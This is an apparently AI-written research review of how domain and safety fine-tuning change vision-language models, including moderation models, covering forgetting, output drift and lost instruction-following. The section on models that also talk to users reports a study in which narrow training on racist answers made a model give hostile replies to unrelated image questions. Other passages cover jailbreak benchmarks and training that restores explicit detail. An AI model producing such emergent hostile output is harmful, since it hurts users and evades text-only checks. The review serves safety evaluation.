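Some of the gap between the Llama models may come from size, since Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters in total and Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion. Majumdar and colleagues also did not measure the safety models' general ability. Their results are a good reason to try a general model first, but they don't show that forgetting made the specialised models worse.

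### Models that also talk to users

If a platform wants the same model to label posts and to answer questions from users or moderators, it matters whether domain training makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, or less likely to behave well in general. This is separate from how well the model recognises harmful content.

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, Gulati and Raval (2026) show how much harm narrow training can do. They trained Gemma3-4B, a small VLM from Google, on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with questions about the person and racist answers. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. The rank of these matrices determines how much the model can change.

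They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to race, 250 with images and 150 without. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how harmful or hostile it was, and the worst of three answers counted. At rank 128, the average was 70.71 on questions with images, compared with 1.37 for the original model, and 41.19 on text alone. At rank 8, the image score was already 39.12 but the text score was only 1.19, so a developer who checked that model with text alone would have missed the damage.

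Gulati and Raval also report that a mixture with only 10 per cent harmful examples raised the image score to 39.12. They give the same score and margin of error for rank 8 with entirely harmful data, so one of the two may be a copying mistake. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from another field lowered the rank-128 score from 70.71 to 40.79. Steering, which subtracts a "misaligned" direction from the model's internal activations as it runs, lowered the same rank-128 score to 50.36 at best.

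These scores measure whether the model gives vile answers to harmless questions, so they are not refusal rates. For a public chatbot, giving such answers is arguably worse than refusing too little. The study covers only one model and relies on another model's ratings.

Moderation training should be much less dangerous, because the harmful material is in the input and the loss is computed only on the answer. When a model learns to answer "unsafe" to a racist meme, training makes that answer more likely after such a meme, but does not directly make the racist text more likely. Gulati and Raval also computed the loss only on the answers, but in their data the answers were the racist statements.

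The distinction is less clear in continued pretraining, where developers may train a model to describe harmful content. In another experiment, Piao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL caption about 100,000 unsafe images. The captions tended to omit explicit details, so they used a more permissive model to restore them, then trained Qwen2.5-VL to produce the revised captions. Its UnsafeBench score rose from 41.71 to 66.96, while its general average fell from 56.92 to 53.37. Describing violence is different from encouraging it, but a model trained to include such details may also refuse less often. Piao and colleagues don't report testing this.

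Even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards, as ordinary fine-tuning did in earlier work that Gulati and Raval cite. The closest published check on a moderation model is in *Yuvion VL*, which reports two in-house tests in which users try to draw out unsafe content over several turns. All four versions of the model improved on both tests, by 3.5 to 27.1 points. This is encouraging, but Qiu and colleagues don't make clear whether the model had to refuse or only recognise the attempt.

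### What safety training costs

A developer could repair weakened refusals with further safety training, which may itself reduce general ability, though in the best case only very slightly. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a training set of 53,101 requests with images, including 10,115 pairs in which the same question is safe with one image and unsafe with the other. The model learns from preferred answers, and also learns to prefer an answer when it comes with the image it fits. This is meant to help the model recognize danger in an image without refusing every request that comes with a disturbing one, such as a request for an article condemning domestic violence.

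This training raised the average score on eight tests of unsafe requests from 71.49 to 96.89 for Qwen2-VL-7B, and from 92.03 to 96.35 for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. The general score fell from 46.92 to 46.12, a loss that could well be due to chance. Qwen2-VL's score on JailBreakV, a test of attempts to get round a model's safeguards, fell from 72.50 to 54.29 after the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 85.00 after preference training. Wu and colleagues also found that the first stage slightly lowered Qwen3-VL's overall safety average, which was already high.

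Safety training can erode general capabilities far more when it changes how a model represents images. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) studies CLIP, a pair of encoders that map matching images and captions to nearby vectors. CLIP can classify an image without training for that task ("zero-shot") by finding the closest caption. An earlier safety method, Safe-CLIP, moves each unsafe image towards one fixed safe caption and away from the other safe captions in the batch. The fixed caption is sometimes a poor match. For example, an image of a gun on a table next to a child is paired with a caption about a cake on a table next to fruit. Safe-CLIP lowered the average zero-shot score from 74.3 to 52.2.

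SafeR-CLIP instead picks the safe caption closest in meaning to the unsafe one, and pushes the image away only from its original unsafe caption. The loss for one image is

log(1 + exp(similarity to the unsafe caption − similarity to the chosen safe caption))

The training loss falls as the image moves closer to the safe caption than to the unsafe one. Because the new target is nearby, the encoder has to change less, and the zero-shot average is 60.2 instead of Safe-CLIP's 52.2. This recovers 8.0 of the 22.1 points that Safe-CLIP lost, but the model is still 14.1 points below the original.

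The size of this loss may not carry over from CLIP to VLMs, since CLIP is not a chat model, although many VLMs use a similar image encoder. The method would probably make a moderation model worse even if it preserved general ability, because Yousaf and colleagues train the encoder to represent a picture of a gun beside a child much like a picture of a child at a table with food, and a moderation model has to detect the gun.

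## What has domain training done to multimodal models in other fields?

The losses in the two moderation projects look fairly typical for training that mixes in a lot of general data. In other fields, models trained this way have usually lost a few percentage points. Fine-tuning on one narrow dataset has caused much larger losses, in one case ten points on MMMU after training on only 5,423 images. There is less evidence than the number of specialised models suggests, because many developers test their models only in the field they trained them for.

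### Japanese financial documents

The closest counterpart to Xuanwu's stage-by-stage scores comes from finance. *Staged Continual Adaptation of Multimodal Foundation Models for Japanese Financial Documents* (Kakimoto and Yanagisawa, 2026) joined an image encoder to a Japanese language model, llm-jp-4-8B-Instruct, and trained the resulting 8.4-billion-parameter model in three phases. The first used about 1.45 million captions, page transcriptions and questions about images. The second used about 150,000 mathematics problems with worked reasoning, and the third used about 55,000 financial questions. No phase reused data from an earlier one. The paper also trained a version without the mathematics phase.

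| Test (%) | Before training | After phase 1 (images) | After phase 2 (mathematics) | After phase 3 (finance) | Phases 1 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 58.5 | 64.3 | 73.8 | 71.6 | 59.6 |
| JP Fin Harness (finance exams and sentiment) | 45.0 | 53.5 | 31.6 | 49.6 | 56.2 |
| EDINET industry (naming a company's industry) | 4.7 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 10.4 |
| EDINET fraud (area under the ROC curve) | 51.6 | 55.4 | 53.4 | 61.4 | 49.9 |

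All of these tests are text-only, and only GSM8K covers a subject other than finance. Financial training lowered the GSM8K score by 2.2 points when it followed the mathematics phase and by 4.7 points when it followed the first phase directly. The larger drop is about two and a half standard errors, but it comes from a single run.

Kakimoto and Yanagisawa's full paper only partly supports their workshop abstract's claim that each benchmark peaked at a different phase. Two of the four tests in the paper's table scored higher after the first phase than after the second or third. When the researchers ran the tests three times with sampled answers, the fraud test also peaked after the first phase, and GSM8K scores were about the same after the second phase (69.4) as after the third (68.8). Financial knowledge still collapsed after the mathematics phase in these repeated runs.

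Kakimoto and Yanagisawa suggest that procedural skills such as arithmetic withstand later training while factual knowledge does not, though they call this a hypothesis and note that the mathematics corpus was much larger than the financial ones. The learning rate was also 40 times higher in the mathematics phase than in the financial phase that followed, so the arithmetic may have survived only because the later learning rate was so much lower.

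The mathematics phase also may not have erased the financial knowledge. Accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 94.3 to 58.1 per cent, then returned to 93.6 after training on 22,503 text questions, mostly calculations from English-language company reports. The model could hardly have relearned Japanese financial sentiment from those questions. More likely, the skill remained but became hard to use because the mathematics phase had taught the model to put every answer in a fixed three-part layout. The exam scores recovered less fully, so the model may have lost some of the knowledge they test.

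### Chest X-rays and geometry

*Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a narrow task. The paper's method, RCPA, addresses a weakness of reinforcement learning. If the model lacks the knowledge to produce even one good answer, every answer in a group gets the same low reward, and comparing them gives no training signal.

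RCPA therefore starts by giving the model most of the correct answer and asking it to write the rest. The number of tokens it reveals is

k = max(0, 1 − 16 · s/S) × (length of the correct answer)

where s is the number of samples used so far and S is the total. The model sees the whole answer at first, half of it after one thirty-second of the samples, and none after one sixteenth. From then on it writes complete answers.

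Each answer gets +1 if it is similar enough to the reference and −1 otherwise. The similarity score weights overall meaning at 0.60, factual consistency at 0.28, and shared names and terms at 0.12. The score required for +1 rises from 0.7 to 0.8 during the first phase. RCPA also gives more weight to questions the model mostly gets wrong and penalises the model for drifting from its original output probabilities.

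The table compares RCPA with full fine-tuning, meaning supervised fine-tuning of all the weights. MME is a set of yes-or-no questions about images, scored in points. The IFEval figures are the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction.

| Training | MMMU (%) | MME (points) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 2,333 | 62.1 |
| Chest X-ray reports, full fine-tuning | 41.1 | 1,623 | 53.2 |
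| Chest X-ray reports, RCPA | 50.1 | 2,321 | 62.9 |
| Geometry, full fine-tuning | 46.7 | 2,172 | 56.9 |
| Geometry, RCPA | 51.2 | 2,315 | 64.1 |
| Captions of everyday photographs, full fine-tuning | 42.4 | 735 | 20.7 |
| Captions of everyday photographs, RCPA | 52.8 | 2,289 | 64.7 |

RCPA's changes on MMMU and IFEval are all small enough to be chance, and the model learned almost as much about the domain as it did with full fine-tuning. On X-ray reports, a measure of word overlap with the radiologist's text rose from 0.116 to 0.334, compared with 0.340 for full fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning without the hints also preserved the general scores, but the model learned almost nothing about the domain, with an overlap score of only 0.118. These measures reward similar wording, so a high score doesn't establish that a diagnosis or a geometry solution is correct.

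The worst losses Yan and colleagues found came from training the model to caption everyday photographs, which must be among the most familiar images for any VLM. This fits poorly with their explanation that forgetting comes from the gap between the new data and the model's original training data. Perhaps the model had learned to respond to everything with a one-sentence caption, which would fail most yes-or-no questions and most IFEval instructions. A sample of its answers would settle this, but the paper includes none.

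Even a small amount of imitation training did damage that reinforcement learning did not repair. When the researchers fine-tuned on a tenth of the X-ray set, about 540 images, before reinforcement learning, the final model scored 1,989 on MME instead of 2,315.

The study is much less informative about LoRA. The LoRA models all scored exactly 60.67 on MMMU, 9.5 points above the original model, whether they were trained on photographs, geometry or X-rays. They also did worse than the original model on the tasks they were trained for. An error in the set-up seems more likely than a real improvement.

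### Medical models trained with general data

Google's MedGemma 4B is a better parallel to the moderation models because its developers continued pretraining an existing VLM, Gemma 3 4B. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (Google Research and Google DeepMind, 2025), they first adapted the image encoder using a training mix in which more than 33 million medical image-text pairs had a weight of 2 per cent. They then continued pretraining the model on a mix of medical images, weighted at 10 per cent, and Gemma 3's original data, which few companies outside Google could have used. For post-training, they followed the Gemma 3 recipe and added medical material.

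The score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 43.6 to 39.1 per cent, and MMMU fell from 48.8 to 47.3. The report calls the decreases minor, which is fair for MMMU, where the change is well within chance. But MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, so its fall is about seven standard errors. The developers chose among pretraining checkpoints by medical scores alone, so they may have passed over one with better general scores. They published no general scores from between continued pretraining and post-training, so either stage could have caused the loss.

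The text-only MedGemma 27B had medical post-training without continued pretraining. In an independent test, *MeditronFO* (2026) found that it averaged 1.9 points less than Gemma 3 27B on MMLU-Pro, IFEval and ARC-Challenge (a school science test), with a 95 per cent interval from 0.6 to 3.2. The paper's own medical fine-tuning of Gemma 3 27B lowered the same average by 6.5 points. The IFEval score fell by 20.0 points, so the combined score on the other two tests must have risen slightly. The three-test average fell for four of the six models that the team fine-tuned, mostly because of IFEval.

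A more recent medical model showed a milder version of the same pattern. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares KMed-31B with Gemma 4 31B on six general text benchmarks. IFEval fell by 2.71 points, and two tool-use benchmarks fell by 2.63 and 1.00. GPQA Diamond rose by 3.20, and MMLU-Pro and a mathematics benchmark each rose by less than a point. The average across the six fell by 0.3 points, while scores on the themes of a difficult health benchmark rose by 8 to 25 points.

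### Projects that tested only the domain

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On Domain-Adaptive Post-Training for Multimodal Large Language Models*, trained three VLMs for biomedicine, food and remote sensing (the interpretation of aerial and satellite images). They first trained a generator to write a question, a short answer and a longer explanation from an image and its caption. A tenth of its training images were blank, which forced it to use the captions too. A language model then checked whether each short answer agreed with the explanation, and the researchers kept the roughly 30 per cent of examples that passed. In biomedicine, human raters scored the filtered examples 75 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 64 for the unfiltered short answers.

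Earlier projects usually trained on captions and then on questions. Cheng and colleagues combined both in one conversation per image and trained in a single stage. With the same food data, this raised LLaVA-v1.6-8B's average from 29.0 to 42.0, though Qwen2-VL-2B did slightly better in biomedicine with two stages.

Cheng and colleagues did not measure general ability. All fifteen of their tests belong to the three fields, and the domain training included no replay of general data. But one of their comparisons suggests that narrow training can damage related skills. They trained the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on recipe data in the style of LLaVA-Chef, an earlier project. Its score for writing recipes rose slightly, from 23.7 to 25.7, but its score for identifying foods in a picture fell from 47.6 to 16.7. With Cheng and colleagues' more varied data, the food identification score fell only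 to 42.0.

In medicine, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining two Qwen3.5 models on 55.68 billion tokens in *InfiMed2*. About 9 per cent of the tokens were general data, included because the researchers expected specialisation to weaken broad abilities. They published only medical scores, so their results don't show whether 9 per cent was enough. Continued pretraining raised the medical average by 0.84 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.80 points for the 27-billion-parameter one, compared with the same fine-tuning alone. These gains are small enough that a modest loss of general ability could outweigh them for some users.

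Remote sensing has a similar gap. In *Filling Before Advancing*, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used about 810,000 samples to train models in three stages, moving from general aerial images to harbour tasks. The older LLaVA-v1.5 scored 70.29 on harbour tasks after this training, compared with 57.95 after fine-tuning on those tasks alone. The gain for Qwen3-VL was much smaller, from 81.09 to 83.37. All their tests use remote-sensing images. A survey of the field, *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (2026), concludes that specialised models lead on only some tasks and that general abilities increasingly determine the scores. If so, developers who don't measure general ability may be missing a cause of poor results in their own domain.

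### What separates large losses from small ones?

The table covers the VLM projects described above. The changes are in percentage points.

| Training | Starting model | Domain data | General data mixed in | General tests | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, phase 3 | the same model after phase 2 | 55,000 questions | none | GSM8K | −2.2 |
| X-rays, full fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5,423 images | none | MMMU; IFEval | −10.1; −8.9 |
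| X-rays, RCPA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5,423 images | none | MMMU; IFEval | −1.1; +0.7 |
| Geometry, full fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57,252 problems | none | MMMU; IFEval | −4.6; −5.2 |
| Geometry, RCPA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57,252 problems | none | MMMU; IFEval | 0.0; +2.0 |
| MedGemma 4B, whole pipeline | Gemma 3 4B | over 33 million image-text pairs | 90% of continued pretraining | MMLU-Pro; MMMU | −4.5; −1.5 |
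| Biomedicine, food and remote sensing | LLaVA-v1.6-8B, Qwen2-VL-2B, Llama 3.2 11B | 40,000 to 510,000 captioned images per field | none | none | not measured |
| InfiMed2 | Qwen3.5 4B and 27B | 51 billion tokens | 9% of continued pretraining | none | not measured |
| Harbours | LLaVA-v1.5, Qwen3-VL | 810,000 samples | none | none | not measured |

The amount of domain data poorly predicts how much general capability a model loses. Full fine-tuning on 5,423 X-rays lowered the MMMU score by more than twice as many points as fine-tuning on ten times as many geometry problems did.

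General data seem to matter more. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (RecGPT Team, 2026) offers the clearest comparison, though its shopping recommender reads text and product codes rather than images. Continued pretraining with general data lowered the model's GSM8K score from 94.31 to 92.65, while the same stage without general data lowered it to 4.70.

Mixing in general data does not always prevent losses, however, when the new task needs a very different kind of output. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that after Qwen3-VL-4B was fine-tuned to control a robot, its score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87 to 0.04 per cent. Mixing in an equal amount of general visual data did not prevent severe losses. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the model must have stopped answering yes or no, though it may still have recognised the objects.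 *Actions as Language* (2025) reports only minor losses for a robot model trained with LoRA on actions written as ordinary sentences, and attributes this mostly to LoRA.

Which parts of a model developers train also limits what a test can detect. In *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), a report on a small cybersecurity model, text scores did not fall while the language model was frozen, and they could not have fallen, because text questions don't use the image encoder or the connector. After the developers also trained the table that converts tokens into numbers, one text score fell from 0.190 to 0.110, and a score for choosing the right tool rose from 0.08 to 0.17.

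These comparisons can't establish whether continued pretraining erodes general capabilities less than fine-tuning does. MedGemma was tested after full post-training, which may have repaired earlier damage or added to it, whereas Yan and colleagues tested their models straight after one narrow stage. Their starting model could also already follow instructions, an ability that a base model mostly lacks and so can't lose. Yuvion VL's losses, like MedGemma's, reflect the whole training pipeline, while Xuanwu's nearly unchanged scores reflect mid-training alone. *InfiMed2* compares two models that received the same fine-tuning, only one of which had continued pretraining first. General tests on both could separate the effects of continued pretraining from those of fine-tuning.

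## Why do general scores fall?

A model's general scores can fall after domain training even if it has lost no knowledge. It may have become biased towards certain words, or stopped answering in the form a test requires. Part of the drop may also date from an earlier stage, when the developers joined the language model to an image encoder. In the experiments that try to separate these causes, lost knowledge accounts for the smaller part of the drop. The Xuanwu and Yuvion developers have not published such an experiment, so applying this finding to moderation models is an inference from other tasks.

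### Adding vision

Developers usually build a VLM from a finished language model, and the model's text ability can fall during that step, before it sees any domain data. Xuanwu VL-2B may be an example, since its pre-trained checkpoint already scored below the base language model on several text tests.

In *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) measured the effect in six released VLMs. They extracted each VLM's language model, gave it text-only tests, and compared it with a related model without vision training. The table shows the results on the 541 prompts of IFEval.

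| VLM | Text-only model | Prompts lost | Prompts gained | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-8B | 43 | 33 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-8B | 56 | 27 | −5.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 83 | 40 | −7.9 |
| InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 96 | 48 | −8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91 | 39 | −9.6 |
| Molmo2-O | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 126 | 25 | −18.7 |

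InternVL3.5's change could be chance, but the other changes all exceed three standard errors. So Qwen3-VL had probably lost some instruction-following ability before Yuvion VL was trained from it, and Yuvion's before-and-after scores don't include that loss.

The text-only models used for comparison may not be the exact models the VLMs started from. InternVL3, for instance, started from a base model, so part of the gap between it and its text-only counterpart may come from different instruction tuning.

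Scores fell most on tests that a program marks by strict rules. Models cut a required 1,200-word essay short, or wrote only "My answer" when the prompt asked for a longer fixed phrase. Scores on knowledge, coding and long-text tests fell much less.

Choi and colleagues trace the damage to the attention sink. At each step, a language model divides its attention among the earlier tokens, in shares that add up to one. Many models give most of it to a token near the start that carries little information. This token, the sink, keeps attention off other irrelevant tokens. Vision training changes the weights that compute the shares. If the sink weakens, attention spreads to tokens that don't matter, and the model presumably tracks an exact phrase or a word limit less reliably.

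Their measurements imply that the median share going to the sink is about 91 per cent in Qwen3-8B, 76 to 81 per cent in the text-only models behind the three VLMs that lost 8 to 10 points, and 56 per cent in Olmo-3. VLMs whose language models have stronger sinks tend to lose less, with a rank correlation of 0.97, or 0.88 across a wider set of 17 VLMs. But the two VLMs with the smallest losses share a language model, and both had reinforcement learning after their vision training, which may have restored some of the lost ability. The correlation is useful for choosing a language model, but it doesn't establish that a weak sink causes the loss.

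Multimodal training can also weaken a model's knowledge. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (November 2025), Arana, Etxaniz and colleagues added vision to two finished 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and a version of it adapted to Basque. They trained the connector alone on captions, then the connector and language model together on about 146,000 questions and answers about images. The resulting models scored lower than the originals on BertaQA, a text-only quiz that emphasises Basque culture. Adding 29,000 text-only examples, 17 per cent of the new mix, made the drop smaller, but Arana and colleagues still call it "considerable".

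The researchers suspect that they used too little text. The content may also matter, because their Basque image data were machine-translated from English and contained no Basque cultural knowledge. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) also reports a loss on knowledge tests, with LLaVA, an early open VLM, scoring below Vicuna, the language model it was built on, on text-only questions from MMLU and ARC. Choosing more suitable image data may not be enough to prevent such losses. In *LinguDistill* (2026), researchers dropped all document and text-reading images from the training of a very small VLM and kept the sources richest in language, but the model's scores on three text tests rose by less than a point.

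Models that learn from images and text from the start seem to avoid most of the loss. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 250 billion text tokens, either alone or with up to 75 billion tokens of images and accompanying text. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks were about the same either way.

Images still take computation to process. The researchers estimated that, to reach the same text loss as a text-only model, a mixed model needs 4.7 per cent more computation with one multimodal token for every ten text tokens, 9.8 per cent more with two, and 16.9 per cent more with three. A developer with a fixed amount of computation would therefore end up with a slightly weaker text model by adding images.

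The same team then tested whether the images themselves do harm. In *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they trained pairs of models on identical text, but gave one model in each pair real images and the other blank padding of the same length. The loss on pure text differed by only 0.006 per cent on average, and scores on 15 text benchmarks were closely matched. The earlier study tests whether adding image-text data does harm, but this comparison can't, because both models saw the same captions.

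The order of training probably explains much of the difference from the Basque result. In the models trained from scratch, pure text made up at least 77 per cent of the tokens throughout, so training could correct any update that harmed text ability. The Basque models finished their text training first, and examples with images then made up 83 to 100 per cent of the final stage.

The tests differ too. Wu and colleagues tested base models, which had no instruction tuning to lose. They put worked examples in most prompts and scored multiple-choice questions by the probability the model gave each option. Such tests would miss most of the damage that Choi and colleagues found. A model trained on 250 billion text tokens also has far less to forget than Qwen3, which was trained on 36 trillion.

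Training from scratch may even help with text. Wu and colleagues found better spatial reasoning on text-only questions in both of their studies, with the most consistent gains in navigation and planning in the second. By contrast, *A failure of Imagination* (2026) found that adding vision to a finished language model, as in Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, did not make it meaningfully better at text tasks that benefit from visualisation.

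To measure how much adding vision lowers a particular VLM's text scores, developers need scores from before and after vision training. They also need a control, because any further training can change the scores. Choi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a text-only relative of Qwen2.5-VL, as their control. Qwen2.5-VL scored 9.6 points lower than the original language model on IFEval and 14.3 points lower on GSM8K, while the control scored the same as the original on IFEval and 5.5 points higher on GSM8K. The ideal control would be a second copy of the original language model, trained on text for the same number of steps as the VLM.

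### Drift in what the model tends to output

Training on a narrow task makes a model more likely to give that task's typical answers, sometimes to unrelated questions. The model then fails other tests even if it has the skills they measure.

The most thorough evidence comes from *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (October 2025), in which Zhu, Gong and colleagues taught VLMs five skills one after another: identifying birds, counting objects, answering questions about medical images, reading text in photographs and telling the time from a clock. The training data contained 107,910 examples and no replay. They tested general ability on eight held-out benchmarks covering diagrams, charts, documents, science questions and everyday scenes.

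They repeated the sequence with different parts of the model frozen. In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, using weights called attention projections, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The network's gate and up projections detect features, and its down projection adds the result to the model's running representation of the token.

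In each cell of the table, the first number is the average gain on a skill just after the model learned it, and the second is the change on the held-out benchmarks after it had learned all five skills. Both are in percentage points. The LLaVA-OneVision figures are averages over three orders of the skills, and the others come from one order.

| Parts trained | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
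|---|---|---|---|
| Whole VLM | +29.9 / −27.4 | +31.7 / −32.0 | +17.3 / −17.5 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 / −23.3 | +36.2 / −35.9 | +16.8 / −24.6 |
| Feed-forward networks | +31.1 / −15.7 | +34.9 / −16.3 | +17.7 / −10.9 |
| Feed-forward, down projection frozen | +30.5 / −2.1 | +28.0 / −8.7 | +16.8 / −4.6 |
| Attention projections | +24.9 / −0.6 | +28.3 / −7.7 | +16.1 / +0.6 |

Training LLaVA-OneVision's whole language model gained 31.8 points and lost 23.3, while training only the attention projections gained 24.9 and lost 0.6. Freezing the down projection kept almost all of full training's gain and lost 2.1 points. Both selective methods also did much better than full training in the other two model families, although LLaVA-NeXT still lost about eight points. Training only the image encoder worked poorly for LLaVA-OneVision, gaining 9.6 points and losing 10.8.

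The 23.3-point loss probably overstates the lasting damage. Zhu and colleagues measured it at the end of each sequence, and two of the three sequences ended with counting or telling the time, which have very uniform answers. When they taught each skill separately to the original model, training the whole language model on counting lowered general scores by 7.7 points and training it on clocks lowered them by 4.6, but the other three skills lowered them by less than a point each. Learning to identify birds caused no measurable loss, even though the bird score rose by 40.0 points. The answers in the bird task were option letters, which several of the held-out benchmarks also require.

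To measure the drift directly, Zhu and colleagues had the models caption 100 ordinary pictures at different points during the counting training. At each position in a caption, they recorded the highest probability the model gave to any of 38 number tokens, such as "2" or "three", and averaged the results:

number bias = average of max P(number token | image, caption so far)

Training the whole language model or the feed-forward networks raised the bias sharply, while training the attention projections barely changed it. Across methods and training steps, the bias had a rank correlation of −0.84 with the held-out score. It also appeared in the captions. Before the counting training, one model described a pair of knitted boots; afterwards, it wrote "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange." It still recognised the boots and their colours, but treated the request as a counting question.

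A correlation like this could arise because both the bias and the damage grow with training. The recovery that followed is better evidence. In one sequence, training on counting lowered the held-out average of the fully trained LLaVA-OneVision from 76 to 63 per cent, and training on medical questions then raised it to 74. The medical data could hardly have retaught the model to read charts and documents. In a follow-up with the same sequence, the number bias rose and fell with the loss of performance, and the captions became ordinary descriptions again. Scores also recovered when the tasks came in a different order, after training on birds.

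Freezing the down projection helps because of where it sits in the calculation. For an input x, the feed-forward network computes

output = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x))

where SiLU is a smooth on-off function and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The model adds this output to its running representation, from which it computes the probability of every possible next token. A change to W_down can therefore make number words more likely almost regardless of the input. With W_down frozen, training can change when the network uses each of its existing outputs, but not what those outputs are.

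The selective recipes seem to cause less forgetting more because of which weights they change than how many. The attention projections have only about a seventh as many weights as the feed-forward networks. But the gate and up projections contain two thirds of the feed-forward weights, and training them lowered scores by 2.1 points, compared with 15.7 for the full networks. A penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities also protected the held-out scores, even though no feed-forward weights were frozen.

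Results from different layers fit the explanation less well. Most of the shift in output probabilities came from the last five of the 28 layers. As one would expect, freezing those layers preserved most of the learning and avoided much of the forgetting. But training only those five layers also caused little forgetting. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because the late layers can't learn much on their own.

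All eight held-out benchmarks use images, so the study provides little evidence about coding or text-only knowledge. It also used far less data than Xuanwu's mid-training, but a developer could easily adapt its counting test for a moderation model by replacing the number tokens with "safe", "unsafe", "yes", "no" and the names of the risk categories. If these tokens become more likely in captions of harmless holiday photographs from one checkpoint to the next, the model's outputs are drifting.

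Drift can also affect which language a model answers in. When Arana and colleagues trained models only on Basque image data, their scores on English questions about images fell drastically. The researchers call this catastrophic forgetting of English, but some of the drop may have come from correct answers given in Basque, which the scoring would have marked wrong.

### Lost format and instruction-following

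A model can also fail a test because it answers in the form that its latest training task required. *SEFE* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025) calls this superficial forgetting, whether or not the model still has the knowledge. It distinguishes this from essential forgetting, in which the form is right but the content is wrong. Superficial forgetting is often a case of output drift, but it is worth separating because a change in the scoring can reveal it.

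Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on eight visual tasks, one after another, and scored the final model in two ways. The strict score required an exact match with the reference answer. For the lenient score, another language model judged whether the response contained the right knowledge. They also repeated the training after rewriting a fifth of each task's examples in other answer styles, such as yes-or-no questions or short explanations, without adding any examples.

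| Full fine-tuning (%) | Strict | Lenient | Strict, with varied answer styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (option letters) | 2.95 | 73.46 | 74.50 |
| ImageNet (category names) | 52.35 | 81.79 | 65.40 |
| Locating objects (box coordinates) | 0.00 | 77.75 | 0.00 |
| Average change since learning each task | −30.42 | −8.65 | −15.44 |

In the clearest case, ScienceQA, the lenient judge found the right knowledge in nearly three quarters of the answers, although the strict score was so low that the model seemed to have forgotten almost everything. Training with varied styles raised the strict score to about the level of the lenient one, which makes the lenient score much more credible. In related runs, the model wrote out the text of the correct option when the question asked for its letter.

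On average, the lenient scores fell less than a third as much as the strict ones, but this comparison is too favourable because the judge was unreliable. Chen and colleagues found that it often gave high marks to irrelevant answers of "Yes". Its score of 77.75 per cent for locating objects is also hard to believe, since the model never gave a correct box. With varied answer styles, the strict score was still zero, but the judge's score dropped to 9.10.

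A correctly formatted wrong answer doesn't prove that knowledge is gone either. Li, Zhang and colleagues show this in *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think* (March 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to name the object in a photograph by choosing among four options, then tested it with familiar and new kinds of images and questions. The table gives accuracy before and after training the language model at a low learning rate.

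| Images | Same question as in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80.11 → 91.37 | 53.35 → 42.95 |
| New | 86.80 → 87.87 | 61.82 → 60.31 |

The only large loss was on new questions about familiar images. These came from ImageWikiQA, which asks for facts about the pictured object, such as an animal's habitat. Every answer was a single letter, so a wrong format is unlikely to explain the loss.

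Li and colleagues suspected that the model was still answering the training question. To test this, they replaced one wrong option in each question with the name of the object. Before training, this change lowered accuracy by about 11 points. After training, it lowered accuracy from 42.95 to 5.55 per cent, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The trained model still recognised the object, but it chose the object's name whatever the question was.

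This shows a strong habit, but not that the habit explains the whole 10.4-point loss on the original questions, whose wrong options did not include the object's name. Results from mixing in other data also support the habit as a cause. Adding flower photographs with the same naming question hardly helped, while adding varied instructions about other images helped a great deal. The lack of varied questions in training therefore seems to have hurt the model more than the lack of varied pictures.

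This result suggests that general suites may not detect the problem, because they mostly pair new questions with new images, and that combination showed a loss of only 1.5 points here. A moderation model repeatedly gets the same kinds of images with much the same question, so a change in a platform's rules amounts to a new question about familiar images. The model could still give the old verdict even if its MMMU score hadn't fallen. This may have happened to the Instruct versions of Yuvion VL, which got worse at applying changed rules to images.

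Developers could run a similar test by asking a moderation model factual questions about posts like those in its training data, with "unsafe" added as a wrong option. If adding this option lowers accuracy much more than it did before the domain training, the model is probably answering the moderation question instead of the factual one.

### Lost knowledge

If drift, format and habit don't explain a wrong answer, the model may have lost the knowledge. This is hard to prove, because a model can fail to retrieve a fact that is still stored in its weights.

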